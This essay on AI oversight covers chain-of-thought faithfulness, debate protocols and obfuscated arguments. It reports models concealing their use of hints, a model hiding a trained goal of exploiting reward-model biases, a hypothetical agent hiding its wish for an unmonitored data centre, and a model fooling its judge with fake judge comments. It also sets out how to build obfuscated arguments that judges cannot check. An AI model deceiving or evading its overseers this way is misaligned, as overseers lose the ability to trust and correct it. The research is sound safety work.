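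In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that a user would read. Developers can read the reasoning, so they can learn things that users can't. Outside researchers often can't read it either, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw reasoning, as Quanta Magazine notes.

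None of these percentages is very firm. In earlier work, Young used three methods to classify the same 10,276 cases, and the resulting faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 points. When the hint was a user's opinion, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The kind of hint can also change the result greatly. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

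Planting mistakes in the reasoning, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did, raises a different difficulty, because the model may not rely on the text that was changed. Kang and colleagues changed single numbers in 256 worked additions, and on average the model's next number followed the change only 39 per cent of the time. At one late step the model only had to copy the total it had already written, yet it gave its original answer about as often as the altered one. It must have got the right total from somewhere other than the text it was copying.

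But the planted error may have changed the model's method. When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing, it openly corrected the error in 44 of the 60 cases they inspected. When they made the change inside the network instead of in the text, changes in the middle layers usually carried through to the next number, while changes in earlier and later layers mostly didn't. They suggest that the early layers detect inconsistencies in the text, and that the model then avoids relying on the faulty step. The model may therefore still depend on its written steps in a sum that nobody has altered. A model could score low on a test with planted errors because it ignores its written reasoning, or because it reads that reasoning closely enough to notice the errors.

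### What a judge needs the match for

Most oversight may not require fully faithful reasoning. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats written reasoning as a scratchpad rather than a full account of what happened inside the model. If a task is too long for a model to do without notes, the notes have to contain some of the real work, so a monitor can learn from them even if they leave things out.

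A judge can check a single answer, such as advice to one patient about laser surgery, even if the decomposition doesn't match the model's reasoning at all. The judge needs to know whether the steps are true and whether they settle the question, and neither depends on what happened inside the model.

Someone who wants to know what the model will do with the next patient is in a different position, because the next answer will come from the model's own criteria. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations reveal about those criteria. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would judge a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

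(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 84 per cent with it, the score is 0.04 ÷ 0.20, or 20 per cent. The 18 models in the study, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their explanations helped, but even the highest-scoring model's left almost two thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected.

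Mayne and colleagues also asked other models that had given the same answer to explain it. These models' explanations were less useful than the original model's own for predicting its other answers, even when they came from stronger models. A tree that someone else builds to support a model's answer has much the same limitation, because it can be an excellent argument and still leave out what the model would base its next answer on.

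Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A judge who wanted only a sound justification might have accepted the principle as a reason for the first choice, but it can't have been what determined that choice. Most misleading explanations had more to do with features central to the task, such as education in predictions of income, than with sex or race. Mayne and colleagues interpreted this more as difficulty in stating criteria than as an attempt to hide a bias.

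The decomposition most needs to match the model's actual reasoning when a judge wants to detect a bad motive, because a model with something to hide can choose arguments that conceal it. The agent that prefers an unmonitored data centre would defend its choice with true claims about cost. Written reasoning may be least reliable in such cases. Young notes that when Anthropic used training that increased models' reliance on hints to earn rewards, the models mentioned using the hints in less than 2 per cent of cases.

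Looking inside a model can help when its own account of its reasoning is unreliable. Anthropic studied a version of Claude that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the automatic graders used in training, by appealing to their biases. The model tended not to reveal this goal when asked directly, but Anthropic found features for it inside the network.

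## Can a sound decomposition be told from a false one?

A judge who only wants the right answer doesn't need to know how the model reached it, but must still know whether the tree behind the answer is sound. In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI studied this problem with people playing the role of the models. They fixed several weaknesses in debate, but found no way to stop a dishonest expert from building a long argument for a false answer that contains an error nobody can locate.

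### Physics debates with lay judges

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the team's work in the second half of 2019. The team points out that paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson will encourage lazy and incorrect answers. Training a model on people's ratings creates the same incentive. If the team could find rules under which laypeople reliably get honest answers from experts, developers might be able to train models under those rules.

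In each debate, two people who knew the physics argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. For example, when an ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts while floating in water, does the water level rise, fall or stay the same? (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water.) The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

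The debaters had trouble with a question about slinky springs, because videos clearly show what a slinky does but they couldn't find a convincing explanation of why. The team mostly avoided questions like this, which the debaters could answer only from observation, so the problem the project found arises even when experts understand the subject.

Many judges recruited online were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so Barnes and Christiano introduced a screening test. Judges had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected people who could follow an argument but couldn't work out the answer themselves.

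The first debates were free exchanges of text, and they didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore a question, pretend not to understand it or change the subject. The team then divided debates into rounds. Under the 2019 rules, each debater supported their position with two to four claims, in at most 250 characters, and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the debate.

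Short claims were often ambiguous, which created a new problem. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "the iceberg" displaces more water, so the water level rises. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't raise the level. If it includes the air, displacing more water would raise the level, but the displacement doesn't increase. The debater could choose whichever meaning suited the part under attack.

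The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made the claim. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. Developers can't save a copy of a person, so the team either had human debaters go back and replay a debate when an answer surprised their opponent or brought in a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds.

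Later rules also made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose where the debate went next. As Barnes explained to Filan, an honest debater who knows where the error is can give up points several times to reach it, then regain them by winning. A dishonest debater who keeps steering the debate towards sound claims will only lose points.

Debaters could also state probabilities, which required a different way of scoring. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 98 per cent and the dishonest debater says 99.99. The dishonest debater will look more accurate whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then loses by about 0.02 in each of those 98 cases but wins by about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so scores higher on average.

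### An error that neither side can find

All these rules depend on the honest debater knowing which claim to attack. In what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If they accept a penalty to choose where the debate goes, they still have to guess which step to examine.

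Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for building such an argument. The debater looks for a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and defends both the claim and the inference in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many substantial false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

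As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they were studying. They published example trees about melting icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. At the early branches they couldn't tell which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it other than reading every node.

Length alone doesn't distinguish a dishonest tree from an honest one, because the honest trees were also long. Two of them had 20 to 30 nodes before Barnes and Christiano had finished half of either tree. At the leaves, the debaters' largest disagreement was between probabilities of about 100 and 96 per cent. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

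The evidence for this is thin. Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can build such arguments at will. The team had written several, looked them over, and concluded that someone who practised would get good at it. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team hadn't systematically tested this. The problems in *Thinking Physics* can mislead even people who know physics well, so experts who had practised on them might do better. The mathematical versions of the problem make it clearer why it is hard to remove.

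### One false leaf in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano describe a version in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that neither debater can settle and that both consider 50 per cent likely to be true, then asserts *A* and *A* ⇒ *F* ("if *A* is true, so is *F*"). Together these imply *F*.

An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Because *F* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is false if *A* is true, and true otherwise. So exactly one of the two assertions, *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*, is false, and the honest debater does not know which.

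To defend *A*, the debater picks another such statement, *B*, and asserts *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. A true claim then always splits into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. With the simpler pair, *B* and *B* ⇒ *A*, *B* might be false even when *A* is true. That would add new errors to sound parts of the tree, and after ten levels about a third of the leaves would be false.

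The debater defends *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way with a statement *C*. This gives four leaves:

| Leaf | False if |
|---|---|
| *B* ⇒ *A* | *A* is false and *B* is true |
| (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* | *A* and *B* are both false |
| *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* and *C* are both true |
| (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) | *A* is true and *C* is false |

Exactly one of these conditions holds, so only one leaf is false, and each leaf has a 25 per cent chance of being false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves, and still only one is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5 per cent chance of finding it. After 20 levels the chance is about one in 21,000.

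A debate that follows a single path does even worse. The honest debater has to guess which half contains the error at each of the ten splits, so they reach the false leaf one time in 1,024. If they knew the right half at every split, they would always reach it.

Suppose the judge initially thinks the tree is equally likely to be sound or false. If 50 random checks find no errors, the probability that it is sound rises only from 50 to about 51 per cent. Even this small rise assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects one sound step in 100 would reject at least one of 50 sound steps about 40 per cent of the time, which would hide the small difference between a sound tree and a false one.

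Checking all 1,024 leaves would find the error. But Barnes and Christiano point out that if developers can do this, they don't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read them. Random checks also work if the argument can be wrong only when it has many errors, as in the earlier example of an expert who relied on two thirds of 99 studies.

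### A number that nobody can factor

Barnes and Christiano also illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Two debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors besides itself. The honest debater runs a primality test, which shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and gives a proof that the test always works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X* and none larger.

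At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater doesn't know which to challenge. If they always knew, they could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand rounds by halving the range of possible factors each time.

The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that it must contain a mistake they can't find. Checking a few steps of each argument is very unlikely to help a judge tell them apart, because the steps of the honest proof will all be correct and the few ranges checked for factors of RSA-2048 will almost certainly contain none.

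As of December 2026, factoring RSA-2048 still appears to be far beyond ordinary computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that 2,048-bit keys remained secure. By the standard estimate, factoring a 2,048-bit number with the best known method takes about a billion times as much work as factoring a 1,024-bit one. Later that month, rumours spread that OpenAI or Anthropic had found a fast way to factor, but The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) reported no public confirmation by 25 November. The result Anthropic announced five days later concerns lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explained that the attack needs a quantum computer and doesn't put current encryption in imminent danger.

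The argument works whenever the debaters can know that something exists without being able to find it. If someone found a fast way to factor, the argument would still work with a different problem as the example.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a fairly short proof would be much easier to find than a factor of a 617-digit number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence that the proof is correct. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano saw no such obvious difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

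### Why learned shortcuts cause the trouble

Barnes ran into an early case while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes squirts water further than the other. Barnes knew that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, since otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. But the dishonest side could argue that, by Bernoulli's principle, pressure is lower where water flows faster, so the pressure must differ between the pipes, and the water under higher pressure goes further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

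The idea that settled the question was quick and reliable, but it didn't involve pressure or speed, so it didn't show which claim about them was false. A model that has learned useful concepts from data may constantly be in this position. Suppose it has learned to recognise from a scan that an eye will heal badly after laser surgery. Its opponent argues that the eye will heal well, using 1,024 statements about tissue, pressure and inflammation. The model's prediction implies that at least one statement must be wrong, but what it recognises in the scan may not help it judge any of them individually.

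Barnes and colleagues describe a counting problem in which a good rule of thumb can fail to help. Suppose both debaters know that 20,000 patients across 1,024 hospitals healed badly, but can only estimate the number for any smaller group of hospitals. The dishonest debater claims a total of 20,008 and divides the extra eight so that the figure for each half looks plausible, then does the same for each quarter, and so on. When the figures are split down to individual hospitals, eight of them are each one patient too high.

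The honest debater is certain the total is wrong, but an estimate for 512 hospitals is too rough to reveal an excess of four, so they have to guess which half to challenge. Ten guesses lead to one of the eight wrong figures less than 1 per cent of the time. Each guess halves the number of errors they can still reach, so after three or four rounds there are usually none left.

Barnes and Christiano distinguish two ways in which the model's concepts can fail to help, one of which is that every argument a person can follow may be opaque to the model. The argument might have to be so long, and in terms so unlike the model's own, that the model couldn't reliably find an error in it. The factored cognition hypothesis could still be true for such a question, since a sound tree might exist, but the model couldn't reliably tell that tree from a false one.

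Alternatively, some arguments may fit the model's concepts well enough for it to find any error, but debate gives it no way to prove this to the judge, even if it has long experience of finding such errors. If the judge knew that an opponent finds 95 per cent of the errors in arguments of this kind, the opponent's failure to find one would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by 20. If the judge thinks the opponent finds only 5 per cent, the same failure multiplies the odds by just 1.05.

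Anything that helps a judge learn how good debaters are at finding errors would help with this second difficulty, but not with the first, because there the debaters can't find the errors.

### What debate loses in theory

The original debate paper's idealised proof shows that a judge limited to polynomial time can use debate to decide any problem in PSPACE (problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory). According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof that may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. No judge could read a proof that long, but a debater who claims to have one can be questioned about single lines, with each question answered by a separate copy of the debater that doesn't know what the others have said. The opponent can then show the judge any contradiction between the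 answers.

This seemed ideal for the factored cognition hypothesis, because debate could reward the model for an answer even if the only understandable argument for it was exponentially large, as long as a person could understand each step. But both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the one false leaf in a tree of any size.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, short for Merlin-Arthur. Merlin, who may be lying, gives Arthur a proof of polynomial length. Arthur checks it in polynomial time and may choose some checks at random. Arthur must be likely to accept a good proof of a true claim and unlikely to accept any proof of a false one.

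For an input of 100 characters, an exponentially large argument might have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, or about 10³⁰. An argument that grows with the cube of the input's length would have a million. A debater with limited time can write out a million lines and an opponent can read them all, but nobody can write or read 10³⁰. Debaters with unlimited computing power could search the larger argument for its error, but real debaters can find it only if the concepts they use happen to help them locate it.

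A reader suggested that each debater start by writing out a full argument in language the judge understands, so that the opponent can quote any unsupported sentence. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how debate would probably run in practice. But it restricts debate to arguments short enough to write down, which again limits it to problems in MA instead of PSPACE.

Such an argument can still be far too long for a person to read, so debate remains useful. But Barnes and Christiano think the argument may have to be small compared with the computation that developers use for training. A network that condenses a huge amount of data into a quick judgment could easily reach correct conclusions whose supporting arguments exceed that limit.

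### The same problem in amplification

Amplification has no opponent who could miss an error, but it has another form of the same problem. In a comment under the post, Barnes described the equivalent of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, developers can't always tell such a decomposition, which gives a wrong answer, from a good one that gives the right answer.

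A patient might have a dangerous combination of two eye conditions, out of about 12.5 million possible pairs. The person asks whether any pair in the first half of the list is dangerous, and then whether any in the second half is. This decomposition is valid because correct answers to both questions would show whether any pair is dangerous. A full HCH tree would check every pair and find any dangerous one.

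A trained model can't do 12.5 million checks each time someone asks, so it has to rely on a pattern. If its training includes 10,000 pairs picked at random, the chance that they include the dangerous pair is less than one in 1,000. The model will almost certainly see only safe pairs and learn to answer no for every pair and every group of pairs. Its answers then agree at every level, and the person concludes that surgery is safe.

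If no pair were dangerous, the person would see the same answers. A model that had learned which conditions interact might find a dangerous pair immediately, but the person would need a reason to believe the model had learned this.

### Can anyone rule such arguments out?

One possible solution is to ban the kinds of argument in which errors are hard to find. Barnes and Christiano thought judges could probably learn to reject arguments like the one about factors of RSA-2048. More generally, they wanted to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors. But the obvious warning signs also appear in honest arguments, which can be long and depend on every step, and can differ from the reasoning that convinced the debater. Banning arguments with either feature would exclude many true answers along with the false ones. Barnes and Christiano also note that mathematicians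 have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years, so even experts can't always recognise a suspicious argument.

A reader proposed that the honest debater start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes called this the obvious next step but doubted that the honest debater could defend the accusation. An expert's suspicion often rests on experience with similar problems, which the judge can't check. Barnes told Filan that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious because energy arguments are usually simpler, but that an outsider to quantum physics wouldn't know what a reasonable argument looks like there. So the second debate would depend on the same sort of learned judgment as the first.

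Barnes and Christiano's remaining suggestion was to stop trying to prove every answer by debate and instead find grounds to trust what models learn from data. Barnes told Filan that rule changes had dealt with evasion and ambiguity but couldn't deal with obfuscated arguments, and that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped. The team turned to imitative generalisation, but a debater could also build an obfuscated argument about what that method's library of notes implies.

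## Which decompositions can be checked without unpacking the whole tree?

An obfuscated argument supports a false answer and contains an error that both debaters know is there but neither can find. After 2020, theorists looked for rules that let an honest debater beat such arguments. Several sets of rules do this, but each works only for certain kinds of trees.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by giving up recursion. One debater has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Suppose the task is to review research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. Deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgment, so the debater predicts how an expert would rule on each study. The opponent reads the transcript and points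 to one step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

An honest debater can win this game with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the length of the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* gives the example of a legal contract, where a person would read the same small number of sentences however long the contract was. Obfuscation doesn't work because the opponent can read every step and predict how the judge would rule on it.

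*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how little a judge has to read. One debater lists the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and the other picks one it says is wrong. With about a million operations, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which one was picked, then three more for its two inputs and its output. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it shows only that the judge's time needn't be the obstacle.

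For real debaters, the written argument may be far too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up from 2024, considers a problem that a model solves quickly with learned heuristics, but for which an argument a person could judge would be about as long as the model's entire training data. In theory, the gap is limited, because human judgment and the model's work are both computations, and computer scientists widely hold that one kind of machine can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. But if a person needs the cube of the model's number of steps, 10,000 steps become a trillion. Imitation alone is also no more useful to the judge than the tree that does a network's arithmetic by hand.

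Recursion could save most of the writing. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps in the model's own terms, and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge. The debater writes out the first 1,000, the opponent picks one, the debater expands only that one, and the opponent picks a step from the expansion for the judge. The debater writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if the argument is obfuscated, the opponent doesn't know which step to pick, so the debater would have to expand all 1,000 and write the full million.

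*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way for the opponent to expose a bluff. In the earlier dispute over the factors of RSA-2048, the opponent could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the debater about the product. If the copy claimed that this number had no factors either, the opponent could prove it wrong. This method requires test questions that only the opponent can answer but that look just like the real ones, and for some problems nobody can produce such questions efficiently. The copy could also reply that it doesn't know, and the researchers had no good way to turn that reply into evidence about the original question.

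### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

Prover–estimator debate, first published in June 2025, lets the opponent be unsure where the error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe the current version. A prover answers the question, and an estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. They then repeat these steps at each level of the tree:

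1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether the current claim would then be true.
5. The prover picks a subclaim to examine next, ideally the one where the estimator is most wrong.

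At the bottom, a person's judgment replaces the random draw.

The rewards depend on whether the estimator contradicts itself. Suppose it gives a 40 per cent chance that surgery is safe for a patient, and the prover says this is too low. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims then imply 70 per cent, the prover gains an average of 0.3 times a weight for that level, and the estimator loses the same amount. If they still imply 40 per cent, the prover gains nothing yet. But if surgery is safe, some subclaim must also have the wrong probability, and the prover can pursue it until a person checks a leaf.

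The protocol uses a condition called ρ-stability to keep an estimator's mistake from being spread too thinly over many subclaims. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion may change with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors depend on each other. When ρ is 4, an estimator that is 40 points off about a claim must be at least 10 points off about one of its subclaims, or its estimates are inconsistent. Because the error can shrink fourfold at each level down, the weights grow fourfold to compensate. With three levels of splitting, the weights are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the final check by a person has a weight of 1.

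The estimator can beat an obfuscated argument without finding the false step. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold, and both sides can tell that exactly one is false but not which. The estimator treats each subclaim as equally likely to be the false one, so it assigns each a 90 per cent chance of being true and the conclusion no chance. The prover can pick a subclaim and argue that 90 per cent is too low. It gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, the prover would have to be able to identify its own error.

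Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that does this well enough on average with moderate extra computation. The computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per split, because the estimator has to consider every combination. One factor in the bound is 64 for two subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The proof uses the correct answers to build the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give developers a way to train one.

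The 2025 preprint also had an error in its main theorem. It defined stability by how much a subclaim's probability could change given the answers to other subclaims. The July 2026 version corrects the definition to use each subclaim's overall probability. Three researchers who joined as co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Honest arguments that fail the test

The protocol needs stability so that an honest prover can win, not to stop a dishonest one. Suppose all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest estimator can say that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true and that exactly one is false. It is then only 10 points off on each subclaim but completely wrong about the conclusion. Unless the subclaims can be split in a more stable way, the protocol has to treat this argument like the false one and reject both.

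Critics replied that the protocol therefore doesn't solve the cases that first revealed the problem. In OpenAI's physics debates, the honest arguments were delicate too, and it was hard to accept them without also accepting false arguments that looked the same. Knowledge learned from data may be especially hard to defend. A model that learned to translate from large amounts of text in each language, with no translations to compare, might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact, stable argument for its translation.

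Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that some problems may have only unstable decompositions, even when both debaters know the answer. But they argue that a prover needs only one stable decomposition and that training would reward it for finding one. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgments. They hope that arguments fall into two groups: proofs that a program such as Lean can check, and conclusions drawn from many pieces of noisy evidence.

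The recent computer-checked proofs make half of this hope look realistic, but many practical arguments belong to neither group. The case for switching on a dangerous machine might depend on ten safeguards that must all work, and an engineer can't prove in Lean that a valve won't stick. The people in the physics debates might have built sturdier arguments if they had looked for several separate lines of evidence, but nobody has tested this.

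### How easily the conclusion flips

In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler game without the probabilities. One debater splits the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. The opponent either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in these answers, which wins the debate at once, or picks a subclaim to examine next. At the bottom of the tree, a person checks one leaf.

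Their measure is fractional block sensitivity. Give each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. Now consider every set of subanswers that would flip the conclusion if all of them were reversed. The weights in each such set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that meets this condition:

ρ = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over *B* ≥ 1 for every set *B* that flips the conclusion.

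The opponent picks each subclaim with probability *t*ᵢ ÷ ρ. To do this, it needs to know how the subanswers combine, but not which ones are wrong. If the conclusion is false, correcting all the wrong subanswers would flip it, so their total weight is at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a wrong one with probability at least 1 ÷ ρ. After *d* levels, it reaches a false leaf with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

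The same definition gives very different results for different kinds of support:

| What the conclusion needs | Sensitivity ρ | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer after three levels |
|---|---|---|
| All ten subclaims | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| A majority of 99, with 50 claimed true | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| A majority of 99, with 66 claimed true | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Any one of ten, with all ten claimed true | 1 | Certain |

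When all ten subclaims are necessary, reversing any one of them flips the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1. In the earlier example of 66 studies out of 99, at least 17 had to be wrong to flip the conclusion, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough and the total is just under 4. When any one of ten subclaims is enough to support the conclusion, all ten have to be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong, so in that case whichever subclaim the opponent picks will be false.

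For the chain of necessary claims, the method is no better than picking one of the tree's 1,000 leaves at random. A 95 per cent chance of catching a false answer would take about 3,000 debates, so checking every leaf would be less work. The tree built from two-thirds majorities has nearly a million leaves, but about 190 debates would be enough for the same chance. Li and colleagues let developers set a limit on ρ in advance, and a debater who exceeds it loses.

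These figures assume a judge who never errs at a leaf. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in 100, an honest debater has about an 85 per cent chance of losing at least one of 190 debates. So developers would have to compare how often debaters lose, which in the majority tree could be about 1 per cent of debates for an honest debater and 2.5 per cent for a dishonest one.

The definition covers how many subanswers have to be wrong, but not whether they are independent evidence. An opponent who sampled the ten papers imagined by Bowkis and colleagues, which all relied on one theory, might find nothing wrong with any of them even if the conclusion was false. The mistake would be in the rule that combines them, which Li and colleagues assume is correct.

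Their protocol works for the same problems as prover–estimator debate, because a decomposition is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. But their guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for it. If each of d levels has sensitivity ρ and every leaf is a different question, a checker must ask at least (1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For a tree with three levels, where each claim splits into ten necessary claims, a checker that is right 95 per cent of the time must ask at least 900 of the 1,000 leaf questions. Protocols can avoid such limits when they can inspect the program that gives the answers, but nobody can inspect human judgment that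 way. They leave open whether a protocol could make better use of what the opponent knows.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) show that one model can prove its result to a judge who makes spot checks, without an opponent, provided that the result would stay the same if a small share of the human judgments changed. Unlike Li and colleagues, they need the whole computation laid out in advance. They suggest making tasks less sensitive to individual judgments by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This guards against careless judges, but it doesn't make a chain of necessary claims easier to spot-check. With three rulings on each of ten claims, a dishonest model has to misreport two rulings out of 30 to change the result on one claim, which is a smaller share than one out of ten with single rulings.

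### What the hypothesis would have to include

The factored cognition hypothesis requires only that a tree of understandable steps exists. The October 2026 protocol accepts a true answer only if the model can also find a good split at every level, answer every question in the tree, and keep the sensitivity within the limit. These abilities may still not be enough, since Lechner and colleagues warn that training can miss a winning strategy.

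The model must be able to answer every question in the tree correctly, but it needn't have reached its conclusion through the tree, so this requirement is weaker than mirroring. A model that can predict from a scan that an eye will heal badly, but can't judge the separate steps of an argument about healing, can't defend its correct answer this way, even if a sound tree exists.

Other learned shortcuts are easier to defend because they rest on many cases, so a few wrong records would not make them false. In the earlier example of 10,000 surgery records, 300 of the 2,000 patients with thin corneas healed badly. Suppose a debater cites those 300 records to claim that at least 4 per cent of patients with thin corneas healed badly, twice the rate for normal corneas. The claim needs only 80 such patients. If it were false, at least 221 of the 300 records would have to be wrong, so a judge who read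 one at random would find an error about 74 per cent of the time.

A correct tally of dark borders on scans would pass the same check. The mistake would again be in the rule for using the tally, this time to predict how the next patient will heal. A forgiving tree can therefore protect a judge against false evidence about a learned pattern, but not against an unsound pattern.

### Tests with trained models

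Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play the prover–estimator game on multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Most experiments used a Llama model with one billion parameters, and others used versions with three and eight billion. GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the person who checks the leaves.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate with the three-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the leaf had little to do with the subclaim above it. The estimator gave nearly every claim a probability of about 50 per cent, although it had access to the passage. Training produced these results even though stronger models supplied the estimator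 with labels for which subclaims were true, help that the theory doesn't assume.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and not only to scale. Their evidence doesn't settle whether scale alone could explain it. The models were small by 2026 standards, the trees were shallow, and training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days. They also didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment suggests that small models can't yet play the game, but it doesn't show whether the rules would work for models that can.

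Google DeepMind had more success with a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to fool it, for instance by inserting fake comments from the judge. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise each solution, and accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between 72.6 and 77.3.

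This result supports debate but provides little evidence about decomposition, because the critic responded to a whole solution in one message and nobody split a disputed step any further. The judge also had to assess the final answer rather than the reasoning. If the critic exposed a flawed step, the judge might still have to solve the problem to know whether the answer was right anyway, which removes much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one step.

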